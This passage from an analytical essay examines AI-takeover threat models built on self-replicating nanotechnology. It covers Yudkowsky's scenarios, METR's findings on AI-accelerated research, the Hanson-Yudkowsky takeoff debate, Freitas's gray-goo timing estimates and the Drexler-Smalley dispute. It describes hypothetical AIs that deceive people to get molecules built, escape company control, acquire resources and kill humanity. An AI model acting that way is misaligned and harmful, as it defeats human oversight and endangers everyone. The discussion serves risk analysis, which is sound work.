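In the last step of the argument, the AI stops depending on people. An AI that runs on power stations and chip factories staffed by people has a practical reason to keep those people alive. Machinery that copies itself using sunlight and air would remove that reason. According to the supplement, an AI might then kill people deliberately or as a side effect of harvesting the planet. The supplement adds that a lead of only a few months could be enough for the first AI with this technology to destroy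 every competitor, including other AIs.

### Replicators with a planner behind them

This danger differs from the one Drexler made famous, in which replicators spread because somebody made a mistake and nothing directs them. Here a nonhuman planner uses the replicators as tools, much as people use the assemblers that grow a rocket engine in Drexler's vat.

The change undermines most of Drexler's reassurance. Copy counters and dependence on synthetic "vitamins" protect against careless engineering, but a planner trying to spread its machines would leave them out. Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 argument is also weaker here, because it was about what manufacturers want. A human manufacturer benefits from the safety of a factory that cannot make the last 1 percent of what it needs, but an AI trying to stop depending on people would aim to close that gap.

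A planner makes gray goo less likely in another respect. Machines that only copied themselves would waste material the AI could use. The AI would have them stop at some point and build something else, such as power plants or computers. It might also choose large factories over swarms, for the reasons Drexler gave. The living world could still disappear, but what replaced it would depend on the AI's goal.

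### How Yudkowsky's version changed

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a design document, so its scenarios are assumptions to plan for and not necessarily predictions. Yudkowsky compares safe AI to a toll bridge. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He therefore told designers to plan for an AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours and has its own advanced nanotechnology. He also called this fast takeoff the most likely scenario.

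At that time he was fairly hopeful. He thought accidental runaway replication was easy to prevent and worried more about people using nanotechnology as a weapon. He called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI because he wanted a friendly superintelligence to arrive first and protect humanity from the danger. In one successful outcome he discussed, this AI would have complete control over matter in human space, acting as a kind of operating system that made it impossible for anyone to harm anyone else without consent.

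Yudkowsky's essay "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, described the manufacturing step. He considered a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and does a year of thinking every 31 seconds. If a supplier took a week to deliver a part, such a mind would have about 19,000 years of thinking time before it arrived, so it would have a strong incentive to get faster tools. Yudkowsky imagined it designing molecules, ordering them from commercial laboratories, and using payment or deception to get somebody to do the remaining handwork. The crude machines that resulted would build better ones, and he estimated that the whole process would take about a week.

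His best-known sentence on the subject, from the same essay, is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The "something else" need not be computronium. In another of his examples, an AI trained to value human smiles fills space with tiny molecular smiley faces.

"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in June 2022, describes the same route to the machinery but is far more pessimistic. In this version, the replicators spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once, before anybody knows there is a conflict. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thought it might well find something better. He also remarked that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he had heard this less since AlphaFold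 2. That DeepMind program largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. His point against those critics is fair, but predicting a protein's shape is only one part of designing a machine, and the later stages of his route require materials that no living thing makes.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* moves the replicators out of the main argument. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable begins to scheme during an overnight run on unsolved mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Exotic machinery and the consumption of the Earth come only at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the supplement that they deliberately chose a takeover that doesn't assume a general ability to build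 things atom by atom. They still think a superintelligence would probably develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but say this guess "isn't critical to the argument".

### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

Sable's overnight task resembles a much older thought experiment, in which somebody asks an AI to settle a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. The conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero and, if true, has major implications for how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI reasons that more computing power would help, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky says he recalls first hearing this version, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

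In section 5.2.6 of the 2001 document, Yudkowsky treats the catastrophe as an avoidable error. He calls it a "subgoal stomp", in which a step toward a goal destroys the goal it was supposed to serve. A person wants a proof for some further reason, and somebody has to be alive to read it. He likens destroying the reader for the sake of the proof to putting on your shoes before your socks, but on a larger scale.

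He thought one of the two main ways this could happen was that the AI would fail to think far enough ahead. As a remedy, he proposed a rule of thumb that the AI should spend a lot of effort checking the consequences of any action that would affect a very large mass of matter. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that its users would object, and that developers would first see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory.

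The other way is for the developers to make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI then has no further purpose that the conversion could defeat, and c in the inequality above is zero. Yudkowsky thought developers would do this only out of "sheer gibbering stupidity". His later pessimism comes largely from doubting that developers can choose an AI's ultimate goals at all, and if they can't, avoiding stupid choices is not enough.

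In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without converting any planets into computing hardware. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

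The proof removes one premise that made the story vivid, because the problem did not need computing on an astronomical scale. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation in 2001 that a capable AI could treat a request for a proof as a request and not as its whole purpose. But it is poor evidence about the underlying danger, which concerns what an unbounded goal would motivate. A system whose only goal was certainty about the answer could still seek more computers after finding a proof, to check for ever less likely errors. In this case, Claude had no means of taking apart a planet. It was working on a bounded task with a mathematician who guided the approach until near the end, according to Alpöge's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

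### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Outsiders can now partly measure the first step of the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks whose results are easy to grade.

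The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's internal benchmark index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

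The cause of the speed-up matters as much to the argument as its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method could produce that pattern without any feedback loop, so METR's caution is reasonable.

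METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found none. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

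On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had reached the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. One way to reach the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year, that is plausibly due in substantial part to AI. The company based its judgment on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of improvement, not on the behavior of its existing models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

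The call had been close for months. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Zinner points out that the November filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the acceleration the company expects.

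This is substantial evidence that the loop exists, at least at one company, but the loop is still far from the takeoff that Yudkowsky asked designers to plan for in 2001. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one year. Fitting it into a week would require about 104 times the baseline pace. Whether the loop can speed up that much depends on whether each gain keeps making the next one easier, and a single measurement of the current speed is not enough to determine that.

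### Hanson's objection

In a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson objected that even very fast progress would not by itself put one AI in a position to take the Earth. Hanson himself thought that machine intelligence could bring the next jump in economic growth, to a doubling time of weeks or months. He had estimated that the human economy once took hundreds of thousands of years to double, then about a thousand years under farming and about fifteen under industry.

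Hanson saw little reason to think that a single AI system in somebody's basement could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many people, who buy from, sell to and copy each other. Britain industrialized first, but it did not leave every other country helpless. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many projects sharing tools and knowledge. If he is right, the last step of the argument fails in its usual form because no single planner gets control of the planet's matter, though people could still do badly in an economy that machines dominate.

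Yudkowsky answered that economic history is the wrong guide, because the human brain stayed nearly the same throughout it. People improved their tools and institutions but could not redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. He also pointed to the last time a new level of intelligence appeared. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in general design, yet humans took over the planet, and chimpanzees got no share of the gains through trade. Finally, he doubted that AIs with different designs could exchange improvements as easily as firms exchange goods.

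A standard growth equation makes part of the disagreement precise. Suppose that an AI's capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = a·Iᵏ,

where a is a constant and k measures how strongly present capability helps to produce more. If k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like that of an economy with a constant doubling time. If k is below 1, growth falls behind any exponential. If k is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in finite time, so in practice growth would accelerate until some physical limit stopped it. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system would probably either fizzle or explode, since steady growth in between would need a delicate balance. Hanson could reply that real economies have stayed near that balance for long periods, despite also using their products to make more products.

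The equation leaves out sharing, which matters a great deal when growth is fast. If two projects grow equally fast and one is three months ahead, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the number of doublings in three months. That is about 1 percent with a doubling time of fifteen years, a factor of 8 with a doubling time of one month, and a factor of about 8,000 with a doubling time of one week. Hanson's forecast of doubling within weeks or months therefore makes small leads dangerous unless followers can copy the leader quickly. Hanson expected that they could, but Yudkowsky disagreed.

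## How fast could replicators consume the living world?

Drexler's imaginary replicators doubled in 17 minutes, while the economies Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about might double in weeks or months. Drexler wrote in 1986 that a tough, omnivorous replicator could reduce the living world to dust within days. The first systematic estimate came in April 2000, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000; "biovorous" means life-eating). Freitas assumed that somebody could build such machines and asked what would slow them down.

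### Growth with nothing in the way

Freitas expected replicators to consume living things because biomass supplies both carbon and fuel. Rock supplies little of either. The Earth's crust contains about 320 parts per million of carbon, compared with 230,000 in living matter, and the natural radioactivity of rock provides roughly a trillionth of the power that even an energy-efficient nanomachine needs.

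The simplest replicator Freitas thought plausible has two of Drexler's robot arms and a small computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At a million placements per second, it needs roughly 100 seconds to copy itself, while the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. The living world held an estimated 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. Freitas assumed that life is 23 percent carbon by weight, like the human body, which implies 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter and at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon-based machines.

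If nothing interferes, the time for a starting mass m to grow to a final mass M is

t = τ × ln(M/m),

where τ is the replication time and ln is the natural logarithm. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the logarithm of that number is 76. The conversion therefore takes 76 × 100, or 7,600 seconds, which is just over two hours. This formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is in place. If machines start work only when complete, the same growth takes 109 doublings and about three hours.

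Because the total time depends on the logarithm of the amount of living matter, halving that amount would save only about 70 seconds. The replication time matters far more. Freitas considered arms that move a hundred times faster, which would let replicators consume all living matter in 76 seconds. He thought that speed was probably unachievable, because faster arms give off much more heat and make more mistakes.

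### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they drift or fly at about 10 meters per second, close to the average wind speed. If they start from N evenly spaced sites, the time they need to cover the Earth is at least

t = √(4πR²/N) / v,

where R is the Earth's radius and v is their speed. One site gives 26 days, which Freitas rounds to 30. A hundred sites give about three days, and a million sites, some 20 kilometers apart, give about 40 minutes.

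An accident would normally begin at one site, so distance alone makes "within days" implausible for accidental gray goo. Distance gives little protection if somebody scatters the machines from aircraft before they start to multiply. A single outbreak is also slowed by crowding, because replicators in the middle of a colony have nothing left to eat and only those at its edge can multiply, as Michael Lorrey (2000) pointed out on the Extropians' email list. If the edge advances at constant speed, the area consumed grows with the square of time, which is much slower than repeated doubling.

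A shortage of sulfur would also slow replicators down. Sulfur makes up between 3.7 and 8 percent of the nanomachine designs that Freitas examined but only 0.2 percent of the human body. Such a replicator would have to process 19 to 41 times as much food to collect its sulfur, so Freitas lengthened the replication time by the same factor. At a factor of 41, 7,600 seconds becomes three and a half days. On these figures, all the sulfur in living things would be enough for only a tenth to a quarter of the final mass of machines, and the rest of the sulfur would have to come out of the ground.

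This constraint is weaker than it looks, because it describes particular designs on paper, and an engineer who wanted a fast replicator would try to use less sulfur. Oxygen is no obstacle, because burning the entire living world would use about half a percent of the oxygen in the air.

### The waste-heat limit

The constraint that Freitas thought most important is heat. Breaking molecules apart and building others from them releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At a steady temperature T, the Earth radiates as much as it receives:

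P + P☉ = 4πR²εσT⁴.

Here P is the heat from the replicators, P☉ is the heat from sunlight, and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and Freitas set it at 0.97. He took P☉ to be 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the replicators release a total heat E over a time t, then P = E/t, and rearranging gives

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷),

with E in joules, T in kelvins and t in seconds.

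For E, he used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials dissipates about 100 megajoules per kilogram when the designer makes no special effort to save energy. For 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules.

If the replicators hold the Earth at 300 K (27°C), it radiates about 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight accounts for 1.75 × 10¹⁷ of that, which leaves 5.2 × 10¹⁶ for the replicators, and the equation gives a time of about 10⁷ seconds. Freitas treated this as the length of the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the second half of the living world. Without any replicators, the equation puts the Earth at 281 K. A warming of 4°C from there allows the replicators only about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use, and the time rises to 5 × 10⁷ seconds, the source of Freitas's best-known figure of 20 months.

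A kilogram of replicators that copies itself every 100 seconds, using 100 megajoules per copy, gives off a million watts, so 52 million tonnes of them would reach the heat limit of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is only 0.001 percent of the mass of the living world, and a freely growing population could reach it in less than two hours. After that, total heat output cannot rise, so new machines appear at a constant rate and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, which means that almost all of the consumption takes place in this slower stage.

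Freitas calculated that burning the whole living world would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the oceans and the land by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. But the machines would be on leaves and soil, and still air conducts heat badly. If all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, they would warm by about 5,000°C. The result would lie between these extremes, with forests burning while the seas stayed cool. A single average temperature for the planet is therefore a rough guide if the conversion takes months and a poor one if it takes hours.

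### How far the answer moves

The equation for t divides by a small difference between two large numbers. In the 4°C case, the Earth radiates 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts and absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷. If it absorbed 5 percent more sunlight and the replicators still had to keep the planet at 285 K, the difference would nearly vanish and the conversion would take about eight times as long.

Freitas remarked that the Earth's actual emissivity, which he gave as 0.69, would lengthen his times by about 40 percent. But with that value in his equation, sunlight alone would hold the surface at 306 K, so replicators could not keep it at 300 K however slowly they worked. The lower emissivity accounts for the greenhouse effect, but his figure for absorbed sunlight still includes the light that clouds, ice and deserts reflect. His original calculation omits both the greenhouse effect and this reflection, and the two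 omissions partly cancel.

A more consistent formula comes from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, who wanted to know how long a growing civilization could go on heating its planet. The warming ΔT above a starting temperature T₀ is given by

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / [(1 − A)S])^¼ − 1,

where Q is the added heat per square meter, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter) and A is the share that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The Earth's actual average temperature is about 288 K. Warming it to 300 K takes 42 watts per square meter, or 2.15 × 10¹⁶ watts in all, which is less than half of what Freitas allowed. Warming it by 4°C takes 6.9 × 10¹⁵ watts.

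Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's total. Plants account for about 450 billion tonnes, and this estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*. The estimate for bacteria is uncertain by a factor of nine. Freitas thought bacteria might make up nearly half of all biomass, but the newer estimate is 13 percent.

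The largest correction is to the heat. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules was for each kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applied it to every kilogram of living matter. Only 23 percent of that matter could end up in machines. His total is five times the energy that the living world would release if it burned. The replicators would have to get the rest from another source, presumably sunlight, which would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that energy collected from sunlight heats an Earth-like planet at most about 30 percent as much as the same energy from fuel.

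Freitas also counted some of the heat twice. He attributed the heat of the entire conversion to the last doubling, then, for the 300 K case, multiplied the time by two to allow for the earlier doublings. This gave him about seven months, but his own total implies a little under four. He did not multiply the 20-month figure by two, so it already covers the entire conversion.

The table shows how long the whole heat-limited conversion would take at 100 megajoules per kilogram. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

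| Assumptions | Earth held at 300 K | Earth warmed by 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's heat total and radiation balance | 3.7 months | 19 months |
| Current estimate of biomass | 1.8 months | 9 months |
| Reflected sunlight and greenhouse effect | 4.2 months | 13 months |
| Heat counted only for finished machines | 1 month | 3 months |

The first two changes nearly offset each other at 300 K. The last one cuts the time by a factor of more than four, to about a month, which is still much longer than Drexler's "days". All the figures are proportional to the energy per kilogram, so a replicator ten times as efficient would finish in a tenth of the time.

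At 300 K, Earth would be 12°C warmer than it is now. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rise of this size could make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals, and that a rapid rise of about 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Replicators working at the 300 K limit could therefore kill much of the living world through warming before they consumed it.

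### Finney's objections

The paper drew a quick response from the Extropians. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to the debate but argued that they did not support his reassuring conclusion. He thought the 20-month case made no sense. Its replicators limit their heat to avoid notice while they consume the planet, but he expected people to notice the loss of New York well before the average temperature had risen by four degrees.

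Finney also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had proposed it for systems in which saving energy is not a priority, but a replicator trying to stay cool would need to save energy. By Freitas's own calculation, plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, which Finney considered a modest improvement on plants, the time falls from seven months to about three weeks. Finney overstated the speed when he added that Drexler's best design would finish within minutes. At 0.1 megajoules, Freitas's table gives about three hours at 300 K, and about 17 minutes if the oceans are allowed to approach boiling.

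Robert Bradbury (2000), who had prepared the web version of Freitas's paper, defended it. He agreed that people would probably notice a stealthy attack in other ways, but said the paper was meant to set limits. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. Most molecules in a cell, for example, move by diffusion, which produces little heat but is slow.

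Bradbury's general point about the trade-off between speed and efficiency is reasonable, but it matters less here than it seems to, because replicators in the heat-limited stage already work far below their top speed. Suppose a machine needs only 10 megajoules per kilogram but takes nearly three hours to copy itself, a hundred times longer than Freitas assumed. With unlimited growth, one machine would still multiply to the full mass in only about nine days. Copying would have to be much slower than that to restore the original seven months. Bradbury's argument about immature technology is stronger, but it applies only to the early years.

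Yudkowsky sided with Finney and identified a more general weakness. Freitas had assumed that a single broken bond disables an airborne replicator. That assumption is cautious in an argument that nanomachines can work, but reckless in an argument that they cannot spread quickly, because a tougher machine would need less shielding and could be smaller and faster. The same criticism applies to the 100-megajoule figure.

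### Detection and defense

Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring would detect the replicators early enough for people to respond. He recommended constant infrared satellite surveillance, research into countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that can forage for themselves.

Finney replied that detection is the easier half of the problem. For the most difficult attacks, Freitas imagined about 10²¹ defensive nanorobots that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas pitted it against replicators less efficient than grass. Peter McCluskey (2000) made a similar complaint on another email list, citing AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as cases in which early warning is not enough.

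Bradbury thought defenders could start with much simpler tools. He proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized chemical sensors to detect the gases replicators give off, and satellites to find hot spots. He also argued that destroying a complicated machine takes far less energy than building one, so a stockpile of beam weapons might be enough.

This could work against an outbreak that spreads from one place. Finney then described an attack from billions of scattered seeds that all start growing at once and simply let the planet heat up. Another post in the thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), estimated that their heat would go from the 4°C level to the boiling level in about ten minutes. That is roughly right, because the second level is about 37 times the first, and a population that doubles every 100 seconds grows by that factor in about nine minutes. Bradbury answered that deserts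 and polar regions hold too little food for uniform growth, so defenders could shelter there, and he was prepared to use nuclear weapons as a last resort. He also doubted that people irrational enough to want such an attack would have the resources to carry it out, but this judgment about attackers doesn't follow from the heat calculation.

### Killing without converting

McCluskey's most important objection was that replicators could destroy a forest without turning all of it into machines. They could convert 10 percent of what they reach and keep the other 90 percent in a "stomach" for later. The destruction would then spread about ten times faster for the same heat. He argued that a proper limit should start from the least energy needed to disable living things, including the energy to build the machines that do it.

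In a passage on deliberate attacks, Freitas calculated that five trillion machines, each with a radius of a thousandth of a millimeter, could kill a person in one second by boring through tissue. Together they would weigh about 40 grams, or 0.06 percent of the victim's weight. Machines in the same proportion to the whole living world would weigh 3 × 10¹² kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators could build that mass in under two hours without exceeding the 300 K limit. The comparison is crude, since other organisms differ from people and the killing itself releases heat. Still, it suggests that distance would slow such an attack more than heat would. The waste-heat limit would slow replicators much more in consuming living things than in killing them.

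The paper also describes replicators that avoid the limit by not consuming biomass. These "aerovores" would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, so they would add little heat. Freitas estimated that a machine with a radius of 275 nanometers could copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the population would dim the Sun by 1 percent, the first obvious sign, after 1.85 days and block it completely three and a half hours later, at 2.0 days. The population would need only a small fraction of the carbon in the air.

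Finney called this an "amazingly virulent threat" and was unimpressed by the proposed defense, in which nanorobots sweep the entire atmosphere with an extremely fine net. But the two-day figure leaves out the weeks that wind would need to spread the machines around the world from a single site. It also requires a replicator made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought such a replicator would be very difficult to make, and Finney doubted that it was possible.

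### "In days" and "never"

Drexler's estimate of days is too short under Freitas's stated assumptions that replicators give off 100 megajoules per kilogram, keep the Earth near 300 K or below, and convert everything. The corrected calculation still gives a month. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can reduce the time to days. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, it falls to three days. Freitas's result therefore applies to a class of machines and not to gray goo in general, because he did not show that no replicator could do better.

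Waste heat limits only how fast replicators could consume the living world, since a population that grows too hot can slow down and continue. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas took 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly generous limit on the heat that technology could add to the Earth. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that this much heat would warm the planet by about 0.6°C. Replicators that stayed within the limit would need about seven and a half years to consume all biomass, as currently estimated, if each kilogram of living matter takes 100 megajoules to convert. They would need a little under two years if the 100 megajoules applies only to each kilogram of finished machines.

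Regrowth is the only natural process in Freitas's paper that could stop the replicators outright. He estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace it. Regrowth could therefore stop only replicators so slow that they would need somewhere between 10 and 250 years to consume all the biomass.

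## Can replicators better than bacteria be built?

All these conversion times are for a machine that nobody has built. Bacteria can copy themselves in 20 minutes, and other life has coped with them for billions of years. Gray goo therefore needs a replicator that is faster or tougher than a bacterium, or that can eat things bacteria cannot. Drexler expected molecular nanotechnology to make one possible, but many chemists and physicists have doubted it.

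### How positional assembly would work

Drexler set out the engineering in *Nanosystems*, which he based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. Its central proposal is mechanosynthesis, which means using mechanical positioning to control which chemical bonds form. A stiff arm carries a molecular fragment that could react with many things, but the fragment only touches the right one.

Such an arm never holds still, because heat keeps all its atoms moving. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness k, its tip wanders in any one direction by a typical distance of

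x = √(bT/k),

where T is the absolute temperature and b is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature and a stiffness of 25 newtons per meter, roughly what Drexler proposed, x is about 0.013 nanometers. That is less than a tenth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times softer would wander by 0.13 nanometers and often reach the wrong atom. This is the main reason Drexler wanted to build with diamondoid.

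The arm in *Nanosystems* has millions of atoms, though *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* mentions a later sketch of a similar machine with only 2,596. *Nanosystems* also describes much smaller parts, such as a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms. In a complete factory, conveyors would carry molecules to the arms, and larger machines would join the resulting blocks into bigger ones. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times per second with very few errors, and Freitas's 100-second replicator depends on that speed.

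### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, became Drexler's best-known opponent. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asks how soon we will see Drexler's robots and replies that "the simple answer is never".

Smalley imagined an assembler that places up to a billion atoms per second, according to excerpts that Finney posted to a mailing list. Even at that rate, one machine would need 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Useful manufacturing would therefore require enormous numbers of assemblers, and self-copying is the obvious way to get them.

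He then raised two difficulties. A chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so he argued that an assembler would need arms to control each of those atoms as well as the one it is adding. The reaction site is only about a nanometer across, which leaves no room for so many arms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often cannot release it in the right place.

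*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) collects four letters in which the two men argued the matter. Drexler replied that none of his designs had the fingers Smalley objected to. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule, and the bonds already present would keep the neighboring atoms in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. This is a good answer to the fat fingers problem, because an argument that also rules out enzymes must be wrong.

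Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and used it against Drexler. If an assembler works like an enzyme, he wrote, it needs water and cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make no silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If an assembler works without water, it relies on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry organic solvents, but this ability does not enable enzymes to make titanium.

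Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming replicators. Chemical groups next to the reactive part of a tool could do the work of a solvent or catalyst. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose a different reaction or product.

In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it will usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably would form anything but "a very, very short list". This objection is better than the original two. Smalley accepted that mechanosynthesis can happen and questioned how much anyone could build with it, which depends on measurements that nobody had made in 2003.

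Drexler had asked for an independent review. The US National Research Council considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 report on the federal nanotechnology program. The council's committee found that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing might achieve, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that engineers would eventually reach. The committee also could not identify the best research path. It did not call the machines impossible, and it recommended funding people who could link the theoretical models to experiments.

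### Heat, sticky surfaces and water

The physicist Richard Jones objects instead that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. He put this view to a 2005 meeting of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, as he recalls in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* on his blog, Soft Machines.

In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones points to three features of the cell's interior: random thermal motion jostles everything, surfaces attract each other strongly, and water is so viscous at this scale that inertia hardly matters. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Shrinking a part by a factor of a thousand cuts its surface area by a million but its mass by a billion, so surface forces become a thousand times more important relative to its weight. Cells make use of these conditions, while rigid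 gears would have to resist them. Random motion brings a cell's parts together, and its proteins do work by changing shape.

Drexler's designs avoid much of this by keeping the machinery dry and in a vacuum. But the machine then has to bring in raw materials without letting in contaminants. This was one of six challenges that Jones set out in 2005, which also included friction, the design of a motor and whether the surfaces of tiny diamond parts would keep their intended shape. Contamination would be harder to prevent in gray goo than in a factory, because a factory can use purified supplies, while gray goo would have to pass bits of leaf and soil through its walls.

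Jones agrees that cells show sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but he doubts that they show much about the mechanical kind. Methods closer to biology have made more progress, including self-folding DNA structures and the particles that deliver messenger RNA in Covid vaccines. He also rejects the complaint that a hostile American establishment held back Drexler's program, asking why China has not developed molecular nanotechnology if it is easy.

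The bacterial flagellar motor is the natural counterexample, because it looks like something from *Nanosystems*. It has a rotor, an axle and rings that work as bearings, measures about 26 nanometers across and turns several hundred times a second. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* says the motor is exceptional among the cell's machines, most of which look much less like human-built ones. The motor also assembles itself in the disorder of a living cell, without a robot arm.

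Some critics go further and argue that any free-living replicator would end up reinventing the cell. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A replicator must turn whatever it eats into energy and reactive ingredients, which takes highly selective catalysts.
2. Such catalysts must change shape, both to grip the right molecule and to let one reaction drive another.
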